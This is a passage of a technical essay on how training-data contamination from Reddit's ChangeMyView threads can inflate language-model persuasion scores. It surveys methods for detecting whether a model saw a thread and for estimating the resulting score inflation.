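The best answer to the first view is that people use a test score to predict what a model will do elsewhere. If the model has a winning reply to 30% of the test's posts in memory but to only 10% of the issues it meets in use, the score is too high. The expected score in use is

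q·w + (1 − q)·u

where q is the share of real cases in which the model has something equally useful to recall. With w = 0.95 and u = 0.81, a q of 10% gives about 0.82, against 0.85 on the test. If q equals r, recall causes no error at all. If q is zero, the whole difference of four points is error. Much of the dispute comes down to this quantity, which nobody seems to have estimated.

There are two reasons to expect q to be smaller than r. First, a test built from CMV selects posts for which a winning reply exists, and most political messages have no corresponding thread. Second, a delta shows only that an argument worked on one person, which is why Freeborn and colleagues call it an idiosyncratic signal. An argument tailored to one poster's reasoning may have little effect on anyone else.

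The strict view also has a weakness, because a test that excluded familiar arguments would understate how persuasive a model is on familiar issues, which are the ones propagandists mostly care about. In a safety test, missing a real danger also does more harm than reporting a score that is a few points too high.

### Which claims recall undermines

If the claim is about risk in use, recalled arguments should mostly count toward the score. A person reading propaganda doesn't care whether the model composed it or adapted it from an old Reddit reply. The score should exclude any advantage that exists only because the test reuses a thread the model knows. Anyone can already copy a winning reply from Reddit for free, so the model adds risk mainly through personalization and scale, which a grade for a single reply barely measures. Experiments with live participants, such as the UK AI Security Institute's,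 come closer to measuring these.

If the claim is that models can invent persuasive arguments, the strict view is right. But removing contamination wouldn't be enough to support the claim. Graders score how persuasive a reply is, not how original, so a model could score 90 on new posts using arguments that people have made for decades. To show that a model invented its arguments, researchers would have to compare them with earlier arguments on the same subject.

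Recall most distorts claims about progress. Suppose two models would both score 0.80 on unseen posts and 0.95 on recalled ones. If the older model recalls 5% of the test posts and the newer one recalls 30%, their scores will be about 0.81 and 0.845. The newer model appears almost four points better, although the two are equally persuasive on unseen posts. This pattern is plausible because larger models memorize more, and threads from 2013 to 2015 have had more time to be copied into newer training data.

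Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a comparable distortion on MMLU. Newer models seemed to get more accuracy than older ones from the same amount of computation. After the researchers adjusted for training on the test task, old and new models followed the same trend. They also argue that unequal exposure may explain why one family of models appears better than another. Their adjustment deals with practice at a type of task rather than recall of particular answers, but both make a trend line hard to interpret in the same way. A developer could defend a CMV score of 85 as a fair description of what its model can do today and still be wrong to treat a rise from 81 to 85 as progress in persuasion.

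## Can an outsider tell whether a model was trained on a given thread?

If a developer publishes its training data, anyone can search it for the thread. With a closed model, an outsider can occasionally prove that the developer trained on a thread by getting the model to reproduce a long stretch of it, but can almost never show that the developer didn't. Researchers have proposed many statistical tests, but these work less well on forum text than early results suggested. Which method an outsider can use depends on whether they have the training data, the probabilities that the model gives to each token, or only the model's answers.

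### Searching open corpora

The usual method is to look for runs of n consecutive words or tokens, called n-grams, that appear in both the thread and the training corpus. Researchers often use runs of 13, because matches that long are rarely coincidental. A 200-token reply has 188 overlapping runs of 13 tokens, and a corpus that includes the full reply will contain all of them. Partial matches are harder to classify. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) counted a text as absent if fewer than 20% of its runs appeared in the training data, whereas an earlier benchmark set the limit at 80%.

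CMV users often quote part of the original post before answering it. If quotations make up a quarter of a reply, roughly a quarter of its runs will match a corpus that contains the post but not the reply. A researcher should therefore delete the quotations before searching.

*Infini-gram* (2024) describes a tool that makes such searches fast. It uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. All copies of a phrase are therefore next to one another in the list, so the program can count them without reading the whole corpus. The developers indexed Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile and C4, about 5 trillion tokens in total. Counting a phrase in RedPajama takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, and the program can also retrieve the documents that contain it.

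A researcher can also use the tool to check whether a corpus kept a thread together, by searching for a phrase from the post and a phrase from the winning reply. *Counting Clues* (2025), which used the tool to study medical diagnoses, mentions two limits. The search is sensitive to capitalization and leading spaces, so a small difference in formatting changes the count. It also finds two phrases together only if they are within 1,000 tokens of each other, so it could miss a winning reply far down a long thread. In Dolma, which stores posts and comments separately, a search for the pair should find nothing even if both texts are there.

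*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) presents another set of tools for counting and searching text in open corpora, and lists checking for benchmark contamination as one use. Nobody seems to have published a search of these corpora for the threads in a CMV test or for claims from Kialo. Searching for the CMV threads would be easy, because the Tan corpus is public and each search takes a fraction of a second.

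OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of index but starts from a model's answer instead of a suspect thread. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, the program splits the answer into tokens and, from the start of each word, finds the longest run of tokens that also occurs in the training data. It then trims runs that break off in the middle of a word and discards any run that lies inside a longer one. For an answer about the singer Celine Dion, the remaining matches included "Born on March 30, 1968, in" and "Her career took off when she won the 1988".

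OLMoTrace could show whether the model's reply to the post on banning cars reused a Reddit user's sentences, but it needs exact matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on computer code with renamed variables. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a rival tool on a measure of how highly each ranked the true source. It would have the same difficulty with a paraphrased argument.

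None of these tools can search a closed model's training data. If a thread turns up in C4, the developer of a closed model could easily have obtained it, but may have filtered it out.

### Asking the model to continue a reply

An outsider can run a completion test using only the model's answers. In *Time Travel in LLMs*, Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) gave a model the beginning of an item from a published dataset and asked it to finish the item exactly as it appeared there. This "guided" prompt named the dataset and included the item's label, if it had one. A second, "general" prompt asked for a completion without naming the dataset. They did this for ten items and counted the dataset as contaminated if the guided completions overlapped with the originals significantly more than the general ones did. In an alternative version, GPT-4 compared the guided completions with the originals, and one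 exact match or two near-exact matches were enough.

On CMV, both prompts would contain the original post, the first sentence of a reply, and an instruction to complete the reply, but only the guided prompt would name the forum. Golchin and Surdeanu argue that only contamination can explain a higher overlap with the real reply under the guided prompt. That seems too strong for forum text, because a model told that it is completing a CMV reply may write more like a CMV user, which would raise the overlap even if the model had never seen the thread.

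The GPT-4 version agreed with human experts on 92% to 100% of the datasets. However, the experts also based their labels on completions, so this agreement doesn't show how often either was right about the training data. In one check with a known answer, Golchin and Surdeanu trained GPT-3.5 on three datasets that had shown no sign of contamination, and the method then detected all three. But extra training on a small dataset leaves a much stronger trace than a single pass over the web. When Shi, Xiang and colleagues tried guided prompts on models with public training data, the AUC was 0.49, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

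Ten items are also far too few for CMV. Cooper and colleagues found that an open model could continue 0.74% of the Wikipedia passages it had trained on. At that rate, a test of ten passages has about a 7% chance of producing even one match:

1 − (1 − 0.0074)^10 ≈ 0.07

A researcher would need to try about 400 passages from a model's training data to have a 95% chance of getting it to reproduce at least one, and probably more for forum replies, which have fewer copies on the web. Rescala and colleagues prompted GPT-4 with excerpts from 100 debates and did not obtain a complete debate, but one would expect that result even if all 100 had been in its training data.

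A long match, by contrast, is very good evidence. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, consider it one of the few sound ways to prove what a closed model trained on, if the match is long (around 50 tokens), the text is hard to predict, and the model isn't just copying from the prompt. Even then, it proves only that the model was trained on a copy of that reply, which could have been in a research paper. Golchin and Surdeanu generalize from a few items to a whole dataset, which is reasonable when developers copy the dataset as one file but less so for a forum, where a crawler may save one thread and miss the next.

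A variation could detect whether the model has seen the outcome. The researcher would give it the thread through the winning reply and ask it to continue with the poster's response. Reproducing the poster's own explanation would count as evidence, but producing a delta symbol or DeltaBot's standard message wouldn't, since the model could guess those.

*Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) describes a newer method from Hallinan and colleagues (2025), which samples completions and scores how many n-grams each shares with the original. This can detect partial recall that a search for exact copies would miss, but partial overlap is also more likely than an exact match to occur by chance.

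### Membership inference

Membership inference tests for weaker traces of training. A model should predict a text slightly better after training on it, even if it can't reproduce a single sentence. The simplest test measures how well the model predicts the whole text, but this also flags ordinary, predictable writing that the model wasn't trained on.

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed a method called Min-K% that looks only at the words the model found hardest to predict. They reasoned that an unseen text usually contains a few very surprising words, whereas training makes such words less surprising. The score is

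Min-K%(x) = (1/E) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. The sum covers only the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, and E is the number of those tokens. A higher score, meaning one closer to zero, suggests that the model has seen the text. Shi, Ajith and colleagues set k to 20.

In a ten-token sentence from a forum reply, with k at 20, only the two least likely tokens count. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.02 and 0.05, their natural logarithms are −3.91 and −3.00, which average to a score of −3.45. If it gives them probabilities of 0.10 and 0.20, the score is −1.96. With a threshold of −2.7, the method would classify the sentence as unseen in the first case and seen in the second. A real test would use a longer passage, since short ones are harder to classify.

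The method needs the model's probabilities for text that the researcher supplies, which many commercial services don't provide. It can also misclassify unseen text as training data if the text consists of common words, as *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out. CMV replies contain many stock phrases, such as "I think you're conflating two things".

Shi, Ajith and colleagues reported an average AUC of 0.72 on WikiMIA, their benchmark of 394 Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 and 394 from 2023 or later. Later researchers found that most of this success had little to do with training data.

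### Why the early results were too good

In the WikiMIA benchmark, every page the models had trained on was at least six years older than every page they hadn't. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how much this matters by separating the two groups without a language model. They trained a simple classifier on which words each page contained. It identified 94.7% of the seen pages, with false alarms on 5% of the unseen ones, compared with 43.2% for the best published membership test. Checking only whether a page mentioned a date after 2022 identified 52.3%. Their classifiers also beat the published results on seven other benchmarks. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, found the same problem in six datasets that more than ten papers had used.

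In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) replaced WikiMIA's older pages with Wikipedia text from the Pile's validation set, which the models under test had not trained on. Both groups were now unseen, so a valid test should have found no difference. Min-K% still separated them with an AUC of about 0.7. When Maini and colleagues compared seen and unseen Wikipedia pages from the same period, Min-K%'s AUC fell to nearly 0.5.

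A researcher who compared CMV threads from 2014 with threads from this year would make the same mistake. The older threads discuss different politicians, laws and technology, and a model could predict their text better for that reason alone. Choosing threads from just before and after a model's training cutoff reduces the difference but may not eliminate it. Das and colleagues found that scientific papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as papers from February to contain either "GPT-4" or a term from a conference template.

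The problem persists in newer work. *Gap-K%* (2026), which introduces another membership test, still uses WikiMIA as one of its two benchmarks.

### How well membership inference works on forum text

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested five methods on models trained on the Pile, comparing text from its training and test sets. One of the Pile's sources is Hacker News, a technology forum that is closer to CMV than most benchmarks are. On Hacker News text, using the largest model (12 billion parameters), Min-K% reached an AUC of 0.533. The best method, which compares the model's predictions with a second model's, reached 0.565.

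Duan and colleagues give two main reasons for these poor results. First, developers usually train on a huge corpus only about once, so a single text has little effect on the model. Detection improved when the researchers tested models that had gone through the same data more often. Second, seen and unseen texts overlap heavily. In Wikipedia pages from the test set, 32.5% of seven-word runs also occurred in the training data. CMV probably has a similar problem, since its users often return to the same arguments.

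The methods are also fragile. When Duan and colleagues changed a tiny fraction of the tokens in a training text, the methods classified it with high confidence as unseen. Users on CMV edit their posts, so the version in a test may not be the version the model was trained on.

In the most careful recent comparison, from October 2026, Shi, Xiang and colleagues tested 18 methods on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, whose training data is public. They matched seen and unseen texts on wording, and on date and quality where they could. The best AUC was only 0.68. Zlib, one of the oldest and simplest methods, was among those that achieved it. It divides the model's prediction error by the size of the text after file compression. Min-K% scored 0.66.

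Even these averages are too optimistic for CMV, because they include higher scores on mathematics problems written for datasets. On questions and answers from the Stack Exchange forums, the more effective methods had an average AUC of about 0.61. If the scores of seen and unseen threads follow bell curves of equal width, a method with this AUC that wrongly flags 5% of unseen threads would flag only about 11% of seen ones.

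Larger models may not make detection much easier, since the average results barely improved between 13 and 32 billion parameters. When Shi, Xiang and colleagues repeated the test without matching the texts, some methods looked much better and others much worse, with AUC changing by up to 0.42. Researchers therefore can't correct for a mismatch by subtracting a few points.

A stronger method is to train many similar models, some with the suspect text and some without, and see what difference the text makes. Hayes and Shumailov (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, did this for models with up to a billion parameters. The method worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. An outsider couldn't apply it to a leading commercial model, because training even one comparable model would cost far too much.

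Better methods might not settle the question for closed models. Zhang and colleagues argue that a membership test is convincing only if we know its false alarm rate, which is how often it would flag a thread that the developer hadn't used. Measuring that rate would require a copy of the model trained on everything except that thread. Newer threads are a poor substitute because the test may respond to their dates rather than to whether the model was trained on them. Threads from just before and after the training cutoff are better, but they don't show how the test performs on the 2013 to 2015 threads that most CMV persuasion tests use, and the developer may have last copied Reddit well before the official cutoff.

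A text can also be predictable to a model that wasn't trained on it, because other pages discuss it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model whose developer removed every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from the training data. The books' text would still be more predictable to the model than a version with a different hero, because the model was trained on reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles. Similarly, a famous CMV reply could be predictable because other people have repeated its argument.

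### Testing a whole dataset

A researcher can strengthen weak evidence from single threads by combining many of them. Suppose seen threads score on average 0.4 standard deviations higher than unseen ones, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.61. Averaging over 100 threads shrinks the random variation by a factor of ten, so the same difference becomes four standard deviations. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) concludes that membership inference works on language models, but only across multiple documents. However, averaging makes a score difference caused by the threads' dates just as clear as one caused by training.

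Maini and colleagues developed a method called dataset inference that combines scores in this way. It needs a suspect set, such as an author's published articles, and a comparison set of unpublished texts of the same kind, such as drafts. The researcher then follows three steps:

1. Split both sets in half and run many membership tests on the first halves.
2. Fit a simple statistical model that gives the most weight to the tests that best separate the suspect texts from the unpublished ones.
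3. Apply that model to the second halves and use a t-test to check whether the two sets still differ.

The method needed only 1,000 passages to distinguish training text from held-out text in every subset of the Pile, at a significance level of 0.1 and with no false positives.

CMV has more than enough threads for dataset inference, but nobody has a suitable comparison set. Replies become public as soon as users post them, and a reply written today to a 2014 post would differ in style, date and motivation. Dataset inference on old threads would therefore have the same problem as WikiMIA. Zhang and colleagues also doubt that drafts are a fair comparison for finished articles.

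Two methods work without probabilities, which makes them more practical for closed models. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) uses only a model's answers, but it can fail if the developer trained on fewer than half of the texts in the dataset. That could easily happen if the developer filtered out a forum's shorter and less popular comments. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a model extra training on part of a dataset and measures how much its output on the rest changes. The change is larger if the model had already trained on the dataset. A researcher could try this with the Tan corpus on any commercial model that customers can train further, but to interpret the result, they would need to know how much the output changes for similar threads that the model hadn't seen.

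Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, found a way to do without a comparison set. Many datasets are lists whose order is arbitrary. A model that hasn't seen the list should have no preference for the published order, whereas one that has may have memorized which item follows which. Oren and colleagues divide the list into groups of neighbouring items and calculate for each group

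s = log P(published order) − average of log P(shuffled orders)

If the average of s across the groups is significantly above zero, the model was probably trained on the list. To test the method, researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on data that included ten test sets, with between one and 100 copies of each. The method reliably detected sets with at least ten copies, and sometimes a set with only two. It found little evidence of widespread contamination in four public models.

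This method would give false alarms on the replies within a thread because they have a natural order. The second reply often answers the first, and a poster's "you've changed my mind about deliveries" makes sense only after someone has mentioned deliveries. A model would give the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one even if it had never seen the thread.

One test checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a file's original order than to shuffled orders. It could work on a research file such as Tan and colleagues' matched pairs of winning and losing arguments, if a researcher shuffled the pairs but left each one intact. The original order would have to be arbitrary, because neighbouring posts in a file sorted by date may be about the same news, and a model could then favour that order without having trained on the file. A positive result would show that the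 developer had trained on the research file itself, including its labels. A negative result wouldn't rule out training on the same threads from a web crawl or an archive.

### Planted texts

Someone who suspects copying can plant a text and see where it turns up. Reddit did this before suing SerpApi, Perplexity and two other companies. According to its *Complaint* (2025), Reddit created a test post that only Google's search engine could crawl and that was available nowhere else on the internet. Within hours, Perplexity's search service returned the post's contents. Reddit concludes that Perplexity or its suppliers had taken the text from Google's results.

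If Reddit's account is right, the trap post is strong evidence of copying but not of training. The complaint describes Perplexity's service as retrieving text and passing it to another company's language model to compose an answer. A few hours is also far too short to train and release a large model. Perplexity says it "does not train AI models on content", according to PPC Land's *Perplexity denies training AI models as Cloudflare documents stealth crawlers*. The trap post shows how a browsing model could find a thread during a persuasion test, but not what a model without browsing retains from training.

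To prove training, a researcher would have to plant the text before the developer collects its data, wait for the new model, and test it with browsing off. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing the planted text at random from a long list of equally likely candidates. A website could, for example, hide a random number in a page. After the model's release, the researcher ranks all the candidates by how well the model predicts them. If the developer didn't train on the planted text, nothing distinguishes it from the others, so the false alarm rate is at most

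k / N

where N is the number of candidates and k is how high the planted one must rank to count as a detection. With 1,000 candidates and a requirement that the planted text be in the top ten, the rate is at most 1%. Like the test of item order, this one doesn't depend on finding similar threads that the model hasn't seen. But the planted text must be meaningless enough that nobody quotes it elsewhere.

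Planting random strings comes too late for the threads in existing CMV tests, but it could protect a future test. A single string may leave no detectable trace in a large model, and a developer's cleaning rules might remove it, so planting many would help. The researcher also needs the model's probabilities to rank the candidate strings.

Zhang and colleagues also consider watermarking, which makes certain words slightly more frequent throughout a text so that a model trained on it uses them more often too. Researchers have detected watermarks when as little as 5% of the training text carried them. Even in Dolma, however, all of Reddit made up less than 3% of the data, so a watermark on one forum would probably be too weak to detect.

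### What each method can establish about a closed model

| Method | Access needed | What a positive result would establish |
|---|---|---|
| Searching open corpora | A public corpus | The developer could easily have obtained the thread |
| Completing a reply | The model's answers | The model trained on a copy of the reply, if the match is long and hard to predict |
| Membership inference | Token probabilities | Very little, because the false alarm rate is unknown |
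| Order of items | Token probabilities and a file in arbitrary order | The developer trained on that research file |
| Dataset inference | Usually token probabilities, plus similar unseen replies | Little for old CMV threads, which have no fair comparison set |
| Trap post | The service's answers | The service obtained the post, but not necessarily for training |
| Random planted text | Token probabilities, and planting before data collection | The developer trained on that text, with a known false alarm rate |

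For a closed model and an old CMV test, the completion test is the best option. A researcher should run it on at least several hundred threads, including some from after the model's cutoff to see how much overlap occurs by chance. If no long matches appear, the researcher can report that the model rarely recites the threads, but not that the CMV test is uncontaminated.

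## How can the effect on a score be estimated?

Proving that a model trained on a test's threads doesn't show how much they raised its score. The inflation is

S − S*

where S is the model's actual score and S* is the score it would have had if its training data had left those threads out. Outsiders can't train that second version of a commercial model, so they have to estimate S* from something else, such as the model's score on newer threads.

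Recall can change a score under one scoring rule but not under another. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a model that had to forecast, as of December 2017, whether Joyce Hargress would win a US appeal over disability benefits. The model put her chance at 0% because it recalled the ruling from the following February. The evidence available in December supported a forecast of about 15%. If a test only counts whether a forecast falls on the right side of 50%, both forecasts are correct and recall doesn't change the score. Under the Brier score, recall improves the result from 0.0225 to 0.

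Even developers find the effect hard to measure. In a talk listed in CONDA's *The First Data Contamination Workshop* (2024), Dieuwke Hupkes of Meta called it "far from trivial to assess" even with full access to the training data. Developers often compare a model's scores on two groups of test questions, those that overlap with its training data and those that don't. *HRM-Text* (2026) counts a question as clean if less than 20% of it matches the training data and as dirty if at least 80% does. On DROP, a reading test, the difference between clean and dirty scores was significant when a match meant 13 tokens in a row but not when it meant 20. On CMV, the overlapping threads would probably also be the popular ones, on which a model argues well with or without the overlap.

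### Comparing threads from before and after the cutoff

Someone without access to the training data can estimate the effect by comparing a model's scores on threads from before and after its training cutoff. Li and Flanigan found in 2024 that language models did better on datasets released before their cutoffs than on later ones, according to Wei and colleagues' paper on the Hubble models. But a lower score on newer CMV threads could have several causes besides contamination.

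One problem is topic drift. A model with a 2025 cutoff has no training data about a law passed in 2026, so it may argue badly about that law. This would be true even if CMV had never been in its training data.

The human baseline also changes over time. If Reddit users now draft their replies with chatbots, the winning replies of 2026 may be better than those of 2014. A model could then beat 85% of the old replies but only 80% of the new ones, even if its arguments were equally good in both cases. Old replies may also seem dated to today's graders, which would raise the model's score on old threads. A researcher could remove much of this difference by paying one group of people to write new replies to posts from both periods and using those replies as the baseline.

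When a test uses a model as a judge, a method that can't remember anything can serve as a control. *Human Agreement and Return Association Are Not Interchangeable Criteria* (2026) did this in finance, comparing a language model's ratings of messages with returns. Two of the controls were fixed dictionaries, which have no training data. If the language model had recalled old cases, its advantage over the controls should have been larger on messages from 2002 to 2021 than on recent ones. It was larger by only 0.009, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.027 to +0.046. However, the top of that interval is more than half the model's association with returns, about 0.08, so a substantial effect remains possible. The researchers acknowledge that the results don't rule out contamination.

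On CMV, the control could be the rule that the longer reply wins. Arnaudo and colleagues found that this rule was right in about 59% of pairs. If a model's accuracy falls by six points on newer threads and the rule's accuracy falls by four, changes in the forum probably explain most of the model's drop.

For writing tests, a second model with an earlier cutoff makes a better control. Suppose one model's training data ends in mid-2024 and another's in mid-2025. Only the newer model can have trained on threads from the year between. Both models face the same posts and human replies, so topic drift and changes in the baseline affect both. The newer model may simply be better, but threads from after both cutoffs show by how much. With made-up scores:

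| Threads | Older model | Newer model | Newer model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the two cutoffs | 78 | 84 | 6 |
| After both cutoffs | 77 | 80 | 3 |

The estimated inflation is 6 − 3, or three points. Part of this could still come from the newer model's general knowledge of that year's events, so the researcher should favour posts that don't depend on the news. The estimate also applies only to recent threads, and the inflation could be larger for the much older threads in the Tan corpus.

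### How many comparisons are enough?

Small differences between scores require a lot of data. Suppose a model wins 85% of comparisons on old threads and 80% on new ones. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of comparisons needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two win rates. This gives 7.84 × 0.2875 / 0.0025, or about 900. The number rises steeply as the difference shrinks:

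| Old threads | New threads | Comparisons needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 80% | 900 |
| 85% | 81% | 1,400 |
| 85% | 83% | 5,300 |
| 85% | 84.5% | 81,000 |

The second and fourth rows are the earlier cases in which a model used helpful recall on 30% and 5% of posts. A before-and-after comparison could detect the effect in the 30% case with a reasonable budget, but not in the 5% case. The two-model comparison needs even more data because it combines four uncertain scores. Detecting the three-point inflation in the example would take about 5,600 independent comparisons in each of the four groups, though using the same posts for both models should reduce this somewhat.

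Several comparisons on one post aren't independent, since a post that suits the model in one comparison tends to suit it in the others. If each post has m comparisons and the correlation between them is ρ, the researcher must multiply the total number of comparisons by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With five comparisons per post and a correlation of 0.2, 900 comparisons become 1,620, spread over 324 posts. Similarly, a few hundred grades on each side produce tens of thousands of possible pairs for OpenAI's percentile score, but its precision depends on the number of separate replies and grades.

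Tests that change the post or the prompt can use the same items twice, which gives a smaller margin of error than comparing different threads. When Arnaudo and colleagues compared their prompts with and without the forum's name on the same 1,600 exchanges, the margin of error was about 2.4 points. With two separate groups of 1,600 exchanges, it would have been about 3.5.

### Does the model's argument resemble its own thread?

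A researcher can also look for the thread's arguments in what the model writes. If the model draws on a thread, its reply should be closer to the replies in that thread than to replies in other threads on the same topic. For the post on banning cars, the researcher could collect ten other CMV posts about car bans and calculate

E = (average similarity to replies in the test thread) − (average similarity to replies in the other threads)

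The measure should compare the meaning of texts rather than their wording. Researchers usually do this with embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.

E will often be above zero even for a model that has never seen the thread. If the poster mentions a bus strike, for example, both the model and the Reddit users will probably discuss it. Only the amount by which E exceeds its value without contamination is evidence of recall. The researcher therefore needs to estimate that value, using either threads posted after the model's training cutoff or replies by another model whose cutoff came before the threads were posted.

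*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) used a similar control for word-for-word recall. It gave 11 models the first 150 words of essays from two public collections and measured how closely the models' continuations matched the originals. The threshold for contamination was three standard deviations above the overlap for synthetic essays generated after the models' training. None of the 22 combinations of model and collection exceeded it. The paper rightly concludes only that the test didn't detect verbatim memorization, since the essays could still have been in the training data.

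Embeddings alone can't show that two replies make the same argument. Spiesberger and colleagues searched training data for duplicates of programming problems and found that only 60% to 85% of the pairs with similarity above 0.8 were real duplicates. They had a language model check the matches. For the CMV matches, people would also need to check a sample.

The researcher could generate 20 replies to each post and compare the win rate of replies that use an argument from the thread with that of replies that don't. Suppose the rates are 88% and 84%. This gap doesn't show that recall helped, because good arguments are likely both to appear in the thread and to win. If the gap is also four points on threads from after the model's training cutoff, recall has added nothing detectable. If it is only one point on those threads, recall may explain the other three.

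### Rewriting the original post

Another test changes the post so that the memorised reply no longer fits. The car post could become "Cities should ban private cars from their centres, with exemptions for deliveries and disabled residents." A model that relies on the original thread would either lose its two best arguments or repeat them even though the new post already addresses them.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, used this approach on MATH, a set of competition problems that require written solutions. They trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on data containing up to 3,162 copies of the test. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies. They then made two new versions of the test, one with the problems reworded and one with the numbers changed. The models solved almost none of the problems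 in either version, like models that had never seen the test.

Such a complete collapse is unlikely on CMV, because those models were too small to do the mathematics without memory, whereas a leading chatbot can argue competently about a post it has never seen. A model that remembers arguments in paraphrase might also score just as well on a post that has been reworded without changing its meaning, so the rewrite has to change which arguments work.

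The result is harder to interpret because the exemptions remove the obvious objections, making the new post harder for any writer to answer. The old winning reply no longer fits either, and if the researcher keeps it as the human baseline, the model's score will rise. People must write new replies to the altered posts. The researcher should also alter some posts from after the cutoff in the same way. If the model's score falls by seven points on old posts and five on new ones, the evidence for inflation is the two-point difference, which would take thousands of comparisons to establish.

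Changing the model's temperature is an easier way to look for signs of contamination. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. Raising it from zero to one cut the scores of Schaeffer and colleagues' lightly contaminated models by about half, but those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. Scores fell more on long solutions than on short ones, since one unusual word can lead the model away from the memorized text. A CMV reply of several hundred tokens, written at an ordinary temperature, is therefore unlikely to be recalled verbatim. Changing the temperature is less useful for detecting remembered ideas, which the model can still express in different words.

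### Planting test items on purpose

The most reliable way to measure how much contamination inflates a score is to train two versions of a model on the same data, add the test items to only one of them, and compare their scores. No such experiment appears to have been published for a persuasion test, so the evidence comes from other tasks.

In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of contamination on translation scores. They removed existing overlap with the test from the training data, trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens, and created contaminated versions by adding test items partway through training. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a reference translation, on a scale of 0 to 100. Adding both the original sentences and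 their translations raised the larger model's score by up to 30 points and the smaller one's by about nine. Scores on a clean test from the following year rose much less, so most of the gain was not a real improvement in translation.

Kocyigit and colleagues found that adding only the original sentences, or only the translations, had a negligible effect after they allowed for changes on the clean test. Adding both as separate documents inflated scores more than adding translations alone, but less than adding matched pairs. Dolma stores CMV posts and replies separately, so if the result carries over, splitting the threads should reduce contamination without eliminating it.

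Later training can make a model forget test questions it has seen. For *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) added multiple-choice questions from seven tests to models' training data. With four copies of each question, a model with 774 million parameters answered 65% correctly, compared with 49% for questions it hadn't seen. But a model with 124 million parameters, trained on about 300 tokens per parameter, showed no significant gain even from 12 copies. They also added four copies of four tests to the training data of a partly trained OLMo-7B. Its accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on average, and 87% of that gain disappeared after 13% of the remaining training.

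The score gain from contamination can fade during training and return when developers turn the model into a chatbot. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, put five copies of a mathematics test and a programming test near the start of an extra 25 billion tokens of training. By the end of that training, the contaminated and clean models scored about the same. They then trained both models further on uncontaminated examples of the same tasks, and a gap of two to four points appeared in most cases. After training on example solutions, the gap appeared only on the contaminated tests. After reinforcement learning, the contaminated models also did somewhat better on related clean tests, so part of that gain was genuine. A forum thread that seems to have no effect on a base model's score could therefore raise the score of a chatbot trained to argue.

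Paraphrased test items can have large effects too. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that a typical programming problem had about four semantic duplicates in every 10,000 training examples. They applied that rate to MuSR, the reasoning test, by replacing 500 of 10,000 fine-tuning examples with duplicates of items from half the test. Compared with clean training, accuracy in three models was 13 to 17 points higher on that half and 10 to 11 points higher on the other half. In one model, part of the difference arose because the clean version got worse during training.

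Olmo 3 gained 16.9 points on the duplicated half and 11.4 on the other. A researcher who compared only the two halves would have put the inflation at 5.5 points and missed any gain that spread to the other half. On CMV, a before-and-after comparison would likewise miss any gain that spreads to new threads. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a related control test alongside the main one. For CMV, the control could test persuasion in a different setting, such as a conversation with a voter.

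### How far do these results carry over to persuasion?

These experiments are most applicable to judging tests, where a remembered answer earns a point just as it does in multiple choice, but they probably overstate the effect even there. Bordt and colleagues planted each question with its answer in exactly the form they later used for testing, whereas a CMV thread records the outcome in a comment that may be far from the winning reply. Models also have low accuracy on CMV pairs, which makes inflation of 15 points or more unlikely.

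The translation results are a poor guide to tests of writing. A model that reproduces the reference translation gets a perfect BLEU score, but one that reproduces a winning CMV reply gets only about a tie. The results on paraphrased problems are more relevant because a model can reuse an argument without its wording. However, a MuSR problem has one correct answer, while a model that doesn't remember a CMV thread can usually find another argument that graders like. Remembering the thread should therefore raise its score less than remembering a MuSR problem would.

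*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) comes closest to a persuasion test because it measures which open-ended answers win. It studies Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. The researchers trained versions of a model that differed only in how much Arena data they used, then tested them on separate prompts of the same kind. Against a fixed opponent, the win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% with some and 49.9% with the most. The gains did not extend to general ability. Training on data from one source can therefore greatly raise a preference score even if the model recalls none of the test items, but the experiment doesn't show how much recalling a particular thread would add.

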